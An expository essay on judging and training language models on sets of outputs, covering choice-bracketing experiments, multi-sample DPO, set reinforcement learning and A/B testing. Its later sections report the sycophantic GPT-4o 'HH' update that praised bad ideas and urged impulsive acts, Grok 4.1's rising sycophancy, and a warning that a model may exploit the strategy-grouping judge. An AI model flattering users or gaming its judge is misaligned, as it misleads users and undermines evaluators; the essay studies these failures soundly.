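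Another approach is to have a language model read many answers and describe how they differ. VibeCheck, which Lisa Dunlap and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for pairs of models. It proposes traits, such as friendliness or formality, and a panel of language models judges which answer in each pair shows more of each trait. In real users' conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, these traits correctly predicted which model had written an answer 80% of the time, but which answer the user preferred only 61% of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. Users' choices are noisy, so no description could predict them all, but a summary can capture what is distinctive about a model without capturing much of why people like it.

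Summaries can also hide variation. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents an algorithm that summarises how teams of robots divide up and order their tasks. It draws a diagram in which each point is a task, labelled with the robots that did it, and arrows show which tasks came before others. If the robots' records don't establish the order of two tasks, the diagram leaves them unordered. The written explanations then use "may", as in "task B may need to be completed" before task C. In two user studies, people answered questions about the robots more accurately when they had these summaries and explanations.

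Boggess and colleagues prove that each diagram correctly and completely represents the tasks in a single run. But the robots may behave differently on the next run, so the researchers suggest predicting future behaviour by simulating many runs and reporting a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. Such a summary would be misleading for the preferences that most need a policy-level judgment. For example, heads is the most frequent result both for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and for one that always lands heads.

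The shortest description of a policy is the rules the model is supposed to follow, which OpenAI and Anthropic both publish. People can decide whether a model should treat requests from rival political parties alike without reading any speeches it writes, and a rule can cover situations that no sample includes. However, they would be judging the policy the developer intended, which may differ from how the model behaves. OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic GPT-4o update that it soon had to withdraw. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had used the model itself, had noticed that something felt slightly off.

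### One patient or many

Even with the same information, people may decide differently about one case than about many. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering a colleague a bet with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a series of 100 such bets. A single bet loses money half the time, while the series loses money overall only about once in 2,300 times, because the colleague would have to lose at least 67 of the 100 bets. Economists and psychologists still disagree about whether it is rational to refuse the single bet and accept the series.

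Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported in 1990 that medical decisions also depend on the number of cases. They asked doctors and students to consider either one patient or a group of similar patients. In one scenario, students decided whether to recommend a risky treatment for a blood condition, where the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm. They were more likely to recommend it for one woman than for many. Samuelson's colleague did the opposite, finding the risk more attractive when he could take it many times.

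The medical result did not hold up well when Dekay, Nickerson and colleagues (2000) gave the blood-condition scenario to 1,013 prospective jurors in *Further Explorations of Medical Decisions for Individuals and for Groups*. They varied whether people considered one patient or a group, whether the risks appeared as probabilities or frequencies, and how the response options were worded. None of these had a statistically significant effect on how strongly people recommended the treatment. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, people who saw the revised wording were more likely to recommend treatment for the group than for one patient, the opposite of the original finding. The researchers concluded that the reported differences were not robust.

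The contrast with Samuelson's bets may be because people add up money more readily than they add up other people's health. Five wins of $200 and five losses of $100 leave one person $500 richer. If five patients each gain ten years of life and five others each lose two, the total is 40 extra years, but the patients who lost two years get none of them. Someone who refuses to offset one patient's loss against another's gain may decide what is best for a single patient and apply that decision to the whole group.

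The same may be true of some judgments about chat models. A brilliant answer to one user doesn't make up for dangerous advice to another, so an annotator might judge the dangerous advice the same way whether they see it alone or among a hundred other answers. Seeing the whole set is probably more likely to change the verdict when the annotator cares about a property of the set, such as its variety or balance.

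### One hire or a whole team

Psychologists use the term choice bracketing for how people group their decisions. People bracket narrowly when they make each decision separately, and broadly when they consider several together. In an experiment Itamar Simonson published in 1990, students received snacks at three weekly meetings. Some chose one snack each week, and others chose all three at the first meeting. The students who chose week by week were significantly more likely to pick the same snack every time, according to *The Isolated Choice Effect and Its Implications for Gender Diversity in Organizations* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2020).

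Chang and colleagues tested whether something similar happens when people choose other people. In their first experiment, participants imagined hiring for a technology company with five vacancies. Some filled one vacancy and others filled all five, choosing from three candidates each time. For four of the five vacancies, one of the three was a woman. People who filled a single vacancy chose a woman 7.4% of the time, compared with 18.0% for people who filled all five.

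The researchers call this the isolated choice effect. They ran six experiments with 3,509 people in total, and the gap went the same way in all of them:

| What people chose | Participants | Women chosen when making one choice | Women chosen when making several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for a technology company | 500 | 7.4% | 18.0% |
| Authors for a school English course | 598 | 24.0% | 29.5% |
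| Technology staff, with a question about diversity afterwards | 502 | 15.3% | 21.1% |
| Technology staff, no statement about diversity | 1,038 across this row and the next | 15.0% | 25.3% |
| Technology staff, told that the company values diversity | | 36.5% | 37.1% |
| Leader of a team in a real business competition | 271 | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Speakers for an academic conference | 600 | 32.2% | 45.8% |

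The third experiment's result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The last two experiments involved real decisions. Participants could earn a dollar if the person they chose for the business competition was on the winning team, and the researchers promised to invite the most frequently recommended conference speakers.

Everyone saw the candidates for a vacancy side by side, just as an annotator comparing AI outputs sees two answers to the same prompt. Participants differed only in whether they also filled other vacancies. Fatigue doesn't explain the result, because the effect remained when people who filled one vacancy also made four unrelated choices, such as picking a couch.

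Chang and colleagues think people pay more attention to diversity when they choose a group, because only a group can be diverse. In the third experiment, people who made several choices reported thinking more about diversity than people who made one (an average of 4.03 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale). In another experiment, most of the candidates were women instead of men. People who made a single choice were then less likely to pick a man than people who made several, which suggests that the effect comes from a preference for mixed groups rather than for women.

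Telling people that the company valued diversity almost eliminated the gap, and had a larger effect than the number of choices. People who filled one vacancy and read the statement chose women 36.5% of the time, compared with 25.3% for people who filled all the vacancies without reading it. A developer might therefore try giving annotators better instructions before asking them to judge whole sets. But if annotators who see one story at a time all follow an instruction to favour female surgeons, training could produce a model that writes only female surgeons.

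The effect also appears to extend to race. Luo, Zhou and Song (2022), in *The isolated choice effect*, ran eight experiments with 2,792 people, who made hiring or firing decisions about groups with more white people than black people. Participants were less likely to choose a black person when they made one choice than when they made several. Choosing several people at once therefore helps black candidates in hiring but hurts black employees in firing. Luo and colleagues point out that companies often hire people one at a time but lay them off in groups.

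*Too Old to Be a Diversity Hire* (Jolles, Juanchich and Piccoli, 2023) replaced the women in Chang and colleagues' hiring task with older men and ran five experiments with 4,096 people. Unlike the original study, it found no effect overall. Two of the five experiments found an effect, but there was none when the researchers combined all five. In the first experiment, people who filled several vacancies chose an older candidate 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.6% for people who filled one. In the second, the difference was not significant (18.3% and 16.2%).

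In one task in the second experiment, an older candidate and a younger one tied for the most experience, but people chose the younger one 66% of the time and the older one 28% of the time. Jolles and colleagues suggest that grouping decisions may increase diversity only when people find the trait neither too undesirable nor too desirable. If annotators strongly dislike a certain kind of answer, showing them a whole set of answers may not make them want more of that kind.

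### When the broader verdict is worse

In some cases, people clearly judge better when they see more. An annotator who reads twenty answers from the digit model that always outputs 7 learns something important that they couldn't have learned from one. But the experiments on choice don't show that people generally make better decisions when they consider several things together.

In the snack experiment, the students who chose everything in advance got more variety but may have wanted less of it when the time came. Chang and colleagues mention several explanations from earlier research, including that people overestimate how much their tastes will change or how soon they will tire of something. In 1995, Daniel Read and George Loewenstein argued that people who choose several things at once often pick more variety than they later want, and named this tendency diversification bias.

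Annotators could make the same mistake with a chat model. Someone who reads twenty answers in an hour may get tired of the model's habit of ending with a short list of next steps, and mark the whole set down. But users who ask one question a week might find the list helpful every time, so the repetition that bothered the annotator wouldn't matter to them.

The hiring experiments don't show which choices were better either. In the technology company, the woman always had moderate experience, so choosing her usually meant passing over a more experienced man. Whether that was a mistake depends on how much a mixed team is worth, and the researchers didn't measure how the teams would have performed. In the business competition, the candidates for team leader had comparable backgrounds, so choosing the woman meant giving up less, but the researchers reported whom people chose, not whether those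 choices led to more wins.

None of these experiments on patients, snacks and job candidates used AI outputs. No published experiment appears to have shown some people language models' answers one prompt at a time and others the same answers as complete sets, to see whether a different model wins. Such an experiment would be easy to run. One group of annotators could compare two models' answers to each of twenty prompts, with a different person judging each prompt, while another group compared the two full sets of twenty. The researchers could repeat this for accuracy, political balance and variety, since grouping is unlikely to affect all three in the same way. If the groups disagreed, the researchers would still need to find out which verdict better predicted how satisfied people were after using each model for a few weeks.

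## Training a model on comparisons between sets of outputs

After annotators compare two sets of answers, the developer has to use their verdict to update the model's parameters. One way is to extend direct preference optimisation (DPO) to pairs of sets, as Wang and colleagues do. In DPO, an answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one.

### From pairs of answers to pairs of sets

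Suppose the preferred set and the rejected set each contain k answers to the same prompt. Multi-sample DPO averages the implied rewards within each set and puts the two averages into the Bradley–Terry formula:

loss = −ln σ(average of preferred set − average of rejected set), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

With k = 1, this is ordinary DPO. When training begins, the new model is identical to the starting model, so both averages are zero and the loss is −ln(0.5), or 0.69. Each update raises the log-probability of every preferred answer and lowers that of every rejected one. All the answers get the same weight, β(1 − σ)/k, which is 0.01 at the start if β = 0.1 and k = 5. As the gap between the sets grows, σ approaches one and the updates shrink. If an answer appears once in each set, the two changes to its log-probability cancel.

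The average comes from treating the answers as independent draws. The probability of a set is then the product of its members' probabilities, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Wang and colleagues divide the sum by k so that the size of a set doesn't affect its score.

They also extend identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of pushing them ever further apart. If A is the average log-probability ratio in each set and c is the target gap, the loss is

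loss = (A_preferred − A_rejected − c)²

Ideally, each A would be an average over everything the source of that set could produce, but the developer has only k samples. The square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. For example, if the true value is 0 and the estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1, its square is always 1. The excess equals the variance of the estimate, which the developer can work out from the spread of values within each set. Wang and colleagues prove that subtracting this amount makes the loss correct on average, or unbiased. The logarithm in multi-sample DPO doesn't allow such a simple correction, so that loss stays biased, though less so as k grows.

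The correction can change where training ends up. Suppose a coin model starts at 90% heads, the preferred sets come from a fair coin, the rejected sets come from the starting model, and c is set to 0.88 so that the exact loss is zero for a fair coin. Without the correction, the extra variance penalizes changes to the odds, so the loss is lowest at 82% heads with one answer per set and at 66% with five. With the correction, it is lowest at 50%. The developer still has to choose the right c. If c were 50% larger, the corrected loss would be lowest at 25% heads.

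### Numbers, portraits and stories

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to pick random integers from a range. They used about 3,000 pairs of sets, with the preferred set drawn from a uniform distribution and the rejected set from an uneven one. Multi-sample IPO produced a more even spread of integers than ordinary IPO on 95% of the 100 test prompts, and multi-sample DPO beat ordinary DPO on 80%. But the ordinary, single-answer methods had already improved on the fine-tuned baseline for 98% and 99% of prompts.

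The image experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 50 occupations, a fifth of them held out for testing. Each preferred set had six images of one occupation, covering two genders and three races, and the rejected images came from the original model. The measure of diversity was the Simpson index, the probability that two images drawn at random (with replacement) belong to different groups. Its maximum is 0.5 for two genders and 0.67 for three races.

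| Training | Gender index | Race index |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| DPO on single images | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| Plain fine-tuning on the preferred images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| Multi-sample DPO | 0.353 | 0.516 |

A gender index of 0.353 corresponds to a split of about 77% to 23%, compared with 94% to 6% for the original model. Plain fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred images without making comparisons, achieved about 85% of the improvement on both measures.

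The fiction experiment used over 8,000 story prompts. Llama 3 8B wrote the preferred stories, with instructions to use five different genres, and the older Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones without those instructions. Wang and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each trained model's mix of genres was from an even one. Multi-sample IPO with five stories per set cut this distance from 0.125 to 0.050. Multi-sample DPO cut it from 0.170 to 0.126 with three stories per set, but only to 0.142 with five. GPT-4o also scored the writing out of 14, and multi-sample DPO with five stories averaged 11.5, compared with 10.6 for ordinary DPO. The preferred and rejected stories differed both in variety and in which model wrote them, so the trained models could have learned from either difference.

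### How much of the gain comes from judging sets?

Multi-sample DPO compares sets, but it scores each set as the average of scores for single answers. It therefore can't score a set with one heads and one tails above both a set of two heads and a set of two tails. If the mixed set beats each of the others equally often in the training data, the gradients cancel at the starting model, so a model that initially answers heads 90% of the time continues to do so.

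The method can still make outputs more varied if the rejected sets show what the model overproduces. If most rejected sets are nearly all heads, the updates make tails more likely. But multi-sample DPO's loss keeps falling as tails becomes more likely, so nothing in the loss stops the updates at 50%. In the integer experiment, Wang and colleagues added a term that trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, because without it the model tended to choose numbers outside the range. In the coin example, this term alone is lowest at exactly 50% heads, so it may account for much of the result in the integer experiment. The single-answer methods used the same term, so it can't by itself explain why the multi-sample versions did better.

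In these three experiments, the researchers labeled the portfolios based on how they had built them rather than on anyone's judgment. Labeling this way also gave the single-answer methods information that no annotator could have supplied. For example, the researchers could label a 3 as better than a 7 because the 3 came from the uniform distribution.

Comparing sets of answers can also reduce labeling errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by training a model to follow instructions, labeling every answer from Llama 3 70B as better than every answer from the smaller 8B version. Some of these labels are wrong because the larger model is better only on average. If it wins 60% of single comparisons and the differences in quality are roughly normally distributed, the average quality of five of its answers beats that of five from the smaller model about 71% of the time. As expected, training on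 sets of two or three answers worked better than training on single answers.

The overall advantage of sets disappeared when the labels were more accurate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare sets of one, two or three answers in a fifth of the data. With these labels, sets of two did slightly better than single answers, but the researchers concluded that single answers work best when labels are free of noise.

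In the instruction-following test, noise reduction seems to explain nearly all of the gain. We should expect this, because a reader can judge how well an answer follows instructions without seeing other answers. The integer and portrait experiments can't separate noise reduction from the benefit of looking at a set. A better test would have people label the sets and include cases where they prefer a mixed set to every uniform one.

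In other methods, too, a set may be only a collection of answers judged one at a time. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) compares groups of accepted and rejected answers. When reward scores are available, an answer goes into the accepted group if its score is above the average for that prompt. This uses more of the data than a single pair does, but no one judges the accepted answers as a group.

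### Scores that belong to the whole set

Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a score f for a whole set of attempts. They call their approach set reinforcement learning. The model makes n independent attempts at a task, and training updates it in the direction

(f(set) − average f) × sum over attempts of the gradient of ln(probability of the attempt)

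Moving the parameters along the gradient makes an attempt more likely. Training multiplies the gradient by a number called the advantage, which is the same for every attempt in the set. If a set scores 0.5 and the average is 0.3, the advantage is 0.2, and training makes every attempt in the set more likely, including any that failed.

If f were just the average reward of the attempts, this would reduce to ordinary reinforcement learning. The other attempts in a set would raise or lower the credit each attempt gets, but these effects would cancel out over many sets. Hamid and colleagues therefore reserve the name for scores that can't be rewritten as an average of fixed scores for single attempts.

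The score they chose, the polychromic objective, multiplies the average reward by a measure of diversity. They tested it in BabyAI and MiniGrid, where an agent moves through rooms to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball". They measured diversity as the fraction of attempts that visited different sets of rooms. They added the objective to PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and also compared it with an older algorithm, REINFORCE. The table gives success rates on 50 layouts.

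| Task | Before training | REINFORCE | PPO | Polychromic PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goto | 34.2% | 73.0% | 46.2% | 80.2% |
| Pickup | 21.4% | 39.8% | 33.4% | 63.2% |
| Synthseq | 20.2% | 45.4% | 32.2% | 47.0% |
| Bosslevel | 20.6% | 33.4% | 38.8% | 45.2% |
| Four Rooms | 70.4% | 89.6% | 89.2% | 92.4% |

REINFORCE with a bonus for rarely tried actions did slightly better than polychromic PPO on Synthseq and Four Rooms. But the polychromic agents did better when they started in a different room, succeeding 60.6% of the time on Goto, against 41.3% for REINFORCE and 21.1% for PPO. Polychromic PPO repeatedly returns to earlier points in a task to try again, which isn't possible in every environment.

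*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) adapted the approach to language models. It samples a batch of answers to one prompt and reuses them to form many overlapping sets. An answer's advantage is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets. The developer can then use this advantage in a standard algorithm.

Suppose a model writes four solutions to a maths problem. A, B and C are correct and use algebra, while D uses geometry and is wrong. There are four possible sets of three. The set ABC has an average reward of 1 and one method among three solutions, so it scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. Each of the other sets has two correct solutions and two methods, and scores 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.44. The average score of the four sets is 0.417. D appears only in sets that score 0.44, so its advantage is about +0.03. Each correct solution also appears in ABC, which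 brings its advantage down to about −0.01. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give each correct solution an advantage of +0.25 and D an advantage of −0.75.

Orney and colleagues want failed attempts at new strategies to earn credit in this way, because such attempts may succeed later in training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems, and had another language model group the solutions by strategy. They compared Poly-EPO with GRPO, a standard method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. Poly-EPO raised pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, by up to 20% on the test problems. The model trained with GRPO did worse than the base model when given as few as 32 attempts.

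Orney and colleagues also tried GRPO with a bonus for answers that used rare strategies, and the base model overtook this version at 32 attempts too. The bonus already depended on the other answers in the batch, so this comparison mainly tests how to combine correctness with variety, not whether to look beyond a single answer. In simpler tasks with unlimited valid strategies, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO. They warn that a model might learn to exploit the judge that groups the strategies.

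Both papers define set reinforcement learning by shared credit, and exclude methods that compare a set's score with the score it would have without one member. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, use that kind of individual credit and prove that it gives an unbiased gradient for their set score. This holds generally, because subtracting a number that doesn't depend on an answer leaves the average update for that answer unchanged. Shared and individual credit therefore train the model towards the same goal, with different amounts of noise, and these methods are distinguished by how they score the set.

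### Variety without a diversity score

GX-Chen and colleagues object to multiplying reward by diversity because it can rank a more varied but less accurate policy above a more accurate one. With the four maths solutions, for example, any set that includes the wrong solution outscores the set of three correct ones. This scoring may be useful for exploring during training, but it poorly reflects what most users want.

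Their alternative starts from uncertainty about what counts as a good answer. The model gives n answers, the algorithm draws one of several possible reward functions at random, and the set's score is the highest reward that any of its answers earns. Suppose half of users want heads and half want tails, and the model answers twice. Someone who wants heads is satisfied unless both answers are tails, so if the model says heads with probability p, the average score is

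½(1 − (1 − p)²) + ½(1 − p²) = ½ + p(1 − p)

If users are evenly split between wanting heads and tails, the expected score for the better of two answers is highest when the model says heads half the time (p = ½). If 60% of users wanted heads, the best policy would say heads 60% of the time. Each user judges only single answers, and the fair coin comes from combining different users' preferences with a score for the best answer in a set. This approach suits a request that could mean several things, but not a judge who wants variety for its own sake.

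*SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) scores a set of a model's solutions by how often the model writes a correct final answer after reading them. A wrong solution can earn credit if it contains an idea that helps. When the model could repeatedly combine its solutions, training on this score gave up to 13.5% higher accuracy than GRPO. When it had a single attempt, the two methods did about equally well, so a test of single outputs would have missed the difference.

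These set scores came from automatic checks of correctness, rules for counting distinct behaviour, or another model's grouping of strategies, not from people judging sets. A developer could instead train a reward model to predict human verdicts on sets and use its predictions as f.

### A score that moves with the model

Any set score can be converted into a score for single answers. Orney and colleagues fix one answer, sample the rest of the set from the current model, and average the set scores, but this average changes whenever the model does. The same is true of any smooth measure of a policy's value, whether or not it comes from sets.

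Let U be the value of a policy and π(y) the probability that it gives answer y. If training changes these probabilities slightly, then

change in U ≈ sum over y of s(y) × change in π(y), where s(y) = ∂U/∂π(y)

The derivative s(y) measures how much U would rise if answer y became slightly more likely. If s(y) were a fixed reward, the same sum would give the change in the average reward. A small step of ordinary reinforcement learning with s(y) as the reward therefore also raises U. The developer then has to recalculate s(y), because the policy has changed.

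Researchers call this reinforcement learning with general utilities. *Towards Scalable General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives the derivation for agents that take many steps, where U depends on how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. It calls s a pseudo-reward. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) gives a more complicated way to find the gradient. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) recasts a broad class of such problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the rewards.

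For the fair coin, let U = −(p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of heads. The derivative is

dU/dp = −2(p − 0.5) = 1 − 2p

Heads therefore gets a score of 1 − 2p and tails gets zero. The score for heads is −0.8 at 90% heads, +0.4 at 30%, and zero at 50%, so training stops at 50%. If each step changes p by a quarter of the score, the model goes from 90% heads to 70%, 60% and 55%, halving its distance from 50% each time. If the developer kept using the first score of −0.8, the model would go from 90% to 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, and end up always saying tails.

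A judge could produce the same moving score, without knowing p or doing any calculus, by looking at pairs of flips. The judge gives a pair 1 point if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The other flip differs from a heads with probability 1 − p and from a tails with probability p, so heads scores 1 − 2p more than tails on average, as in the derivation. The average score of a pair is 2p(1 − p), which equals 0.5 − 2(p − 0.5)², so ranking coins by it gives the same order as U.

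One of the earlier remedies for the coin problem also fits this pattern. Sinha and colleagues divide an outcome's reward r by its current probability π(y). The result is the derivative, with respect to π(y), of the sum of r × ln π(y) over all outcomes. That sum is highest when the probabilities are proportional to the rewards.

To calculate a moving score directly, the developer needs to know what the model currently does. Estimating p from a hundred coin flips gives a typical error of about 0.05 when p is near 0.5, so the score 1 − 2p is off by about 0.1. That error is enough to push a nearly fair coin the wrong way on some steps. Counting becomes impractical when U depends on a huge number of situations, so Barakat and colleagues train a second model to estimate how often each one occurs. A chatbot developer who cares about one proportion, such as the share of women among fictional surgeons,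 could estimate it by classifying a sample of stories.

De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025) use the idea in *Flow Density Control* to train models that generate images and molecules. Their algorithm calculates the output scores for the current model, runs a round of ordinary fine-tuning with a KL penalty for straying from that model, and repeats. With a penalty strength of 1, the coin would go from 90% heads to 80%, 69%, 60% and 55% in successive rounds. They prove that if U is concave, as it is for the coin, and every round is solved exactly, the remaining shortfall is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds. If U isn't concave, they show only that, under weaker conditions, training settles at a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy.

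In a small test where a few outputs had very high costs, De Santi and colleagues tried to lower the average cost of the worst 1% of outputs, which was 262.5 for the starting model. Fine-tuning for a better overall average raised it to 288.2, while two rounds of their method cut it to 90.0. In a molecule-design task, they tried to improve the average of the best 0.2% of outputs instead. Their method reached 41.8, compared with 39.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, but its average over all molecules was lower (27.5 against 29.1).

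A developer can keep using human judgments of sets as the model changes, provided that a reward model trained on them still predicts what people would think of the new sets. Scores for single answers become outdated. When almost all the surgeons in a model's stories are men, a story about a female surgeon deserves a high score, but once half are women, the same story deserves no bonus.

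## Trials that give different users different models

In a deployment trial, or A/B test, people use the models instead of reading samples of their output. The users' own prompts produce a representative sample of answers, so nobody has to pick one. But a trial compares models only on what it measures. In April 2025, a trial at OpenAI favoured a model that the company withdrew within days.

### From candidates to a launch decision

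The developer first needs candidate models to test. OpenAI tests many small changes to its training process separately, then combines them into one updated model. Before users see that model, the company runs it on fixed sets of prompts in areas such as maths and coding, has internal experts talk with it, and checks its safety.

The developer assigns users to models at random. If people could choose, enthusiasts would probably pick the new model, and the developer couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or from the people who chose it. Each user should also keep the same version throughout the trial. Someone who gets a different model with every message can't grow tired of a particular model or learn which tasks to trust it with.

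After a period of ordinary use, the developer compares the groups on measures such as thumbs-up rates and patterns of use. The new model's estimated effect on each measure is its group's average minus the other group's. With enough users, chance differences between the groups become small.

People who leave can distort the comparison. Suppose each model gets 1,000 users. Everyone stays with the old model, and 700 of them are satisfied. The new model causes 400 people to leave, and 480 of the remaining 600 are satisfied. A survey of current users would show 80% satisfaction with the new model and 70% with the old one. But only 48% of the people who started with the new model are still using it and satisfied. Researchers therefore try to count all users in the group they started in, a method called intention-to-treat analysis.

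Finally, the developer has to decide whether to launch the new model. A trial might find a few more thumbs-ups per thousand answers and slightly shorter conversations, and the developer has to judge how to weigh one change against the other, because no statistical method can determine that.

### Comparing two answers on live traffic

Companies also use live traffic to collect ordinary comparisons between answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November 2025, when the company sent early builds of its new chat model to a growing share of traffic on its website, its apps and X. During the rollout, xAI ran blind comparisons between pairs of answers, and Grok 4.1 beat the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI doesn't say whether people or models judged the answers.

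Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that win rate corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6478 / 0.3522), or about 0.61. The win rate averages judgments of individual outputs, so it has the same blind spots as paid annotators' comparisons, even though the prompts came from real users. If xAI kept each user on one build, it could also have compared how the two groups behaved over the two weeks, but it reports only the win rate from the rollout.

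xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, includes a test of sycophancy. A user asks which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, for example, and adds that they think it's nitrogen. Grok 4.1 went along with suggestions like this 19% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 23% when it didn't, compared with 7% for the earlier Grok 4. This was despite training meant to reduce sycophancy. xAI doesn't name the model that Grok 4.1 beat in the rollout, so the two comparisons may not have the same baseline, and they don't show that flattery won any votes. But a model can evidently win nearly two-thirds of blind comparisons while giving in to users more often than one of its predecessors.

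### How OpenAI came to release HH

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer is ahead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 it is behind by 0.2. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and the KL penalty is β = 0.1, the ideal trained model gives the honest answer 98% of the time with the first set of weights and 12% with the second.

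Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data has its own biases. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) says he understands why frustrated people click thumbs-down but has long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in whether it is brilliant, unlike a paid rater.

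According to the New York Times investigation reprinted by the Khaleej Times, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and gave the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. Users preferred the version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Most of OpenAI's other tests also had good results, but none of its pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and its safety tests mostly covered harm that malicious users might cause.

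HH then went through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers talk with a model and judge how it comes across. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning. It said hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were more worried about tone and style, and others said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

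OpenAI went with the users, beginning the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day. Complaints started right away. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and had problems too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. The Times reports that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because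 it would lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement on the episode, the company said it would weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback.

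### Which judgment failed?

Clicks on single answers helped cause the problem. When OpenAI's teams examined HH, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked, according to the Times. The company had also tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. It now thinks each may have contributed to the sycophancy when they were combined, an effect that testing one change at a time could easily miss.

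The A/B test evaluated the combined model but still didn't reveal the problem. Its result may well have been accurate, since the people in the trial did like HH, and the complaints after launch came from what the Times calls OpenAI's "most vocal users", who weren't a random sample. The trial measured whether people liked the model and came back, but OpenAI also needed to know whether it was flattering them in ways that harmed them. A larger trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same result more precisely.

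Each person in the trial also saw only their own conversations. Someone who hears that their idea is brilliant can't know that the model tells nearly everyone the same thing. After the launch, people could compare answers in public and test the model with deliberately bad ideas. The reply praising the soggy cereal cafe was damning because it suggested that the model's praise for other ideas meant little.

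Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a trial that gave the new model to 10,000 people, that would be about seven users. Even if the model made all seven much worse, the average thumbs-up rate would barely change.

The experts made a different kind of policy-level judgment and did better. They could try the same model on many topics, knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave, and weren't asking about their own lives. But their verdict was hard to weigh against the numbers. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, and says AI researchers tend to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He adds that many models seem odd and that testers often struggle to say what is wrong with them.

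A developer should take such a feeling more seriously if experts rarely raise false alarms. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty ones. If they also object to 30% of the good ones, an objection raises the chance of a fault from 10% to only 23%. If they object to just 5% of the good ones, it raises the chance to 64%. A company could estimate these rates by recording its testers' objections before each launch and checking later which updates were faulty, including those the testers didn't object to. Neither OpenAI's account nor the Times mentions any objection to GG, although Altman thought that version was sycophantic too.

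### Measuring what happens to users

OpenAI had already worked on a trial that measured more than whether people liked a model. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. Some participants could talk about anything, while others got daily prompts on personal topics or on impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped technology.

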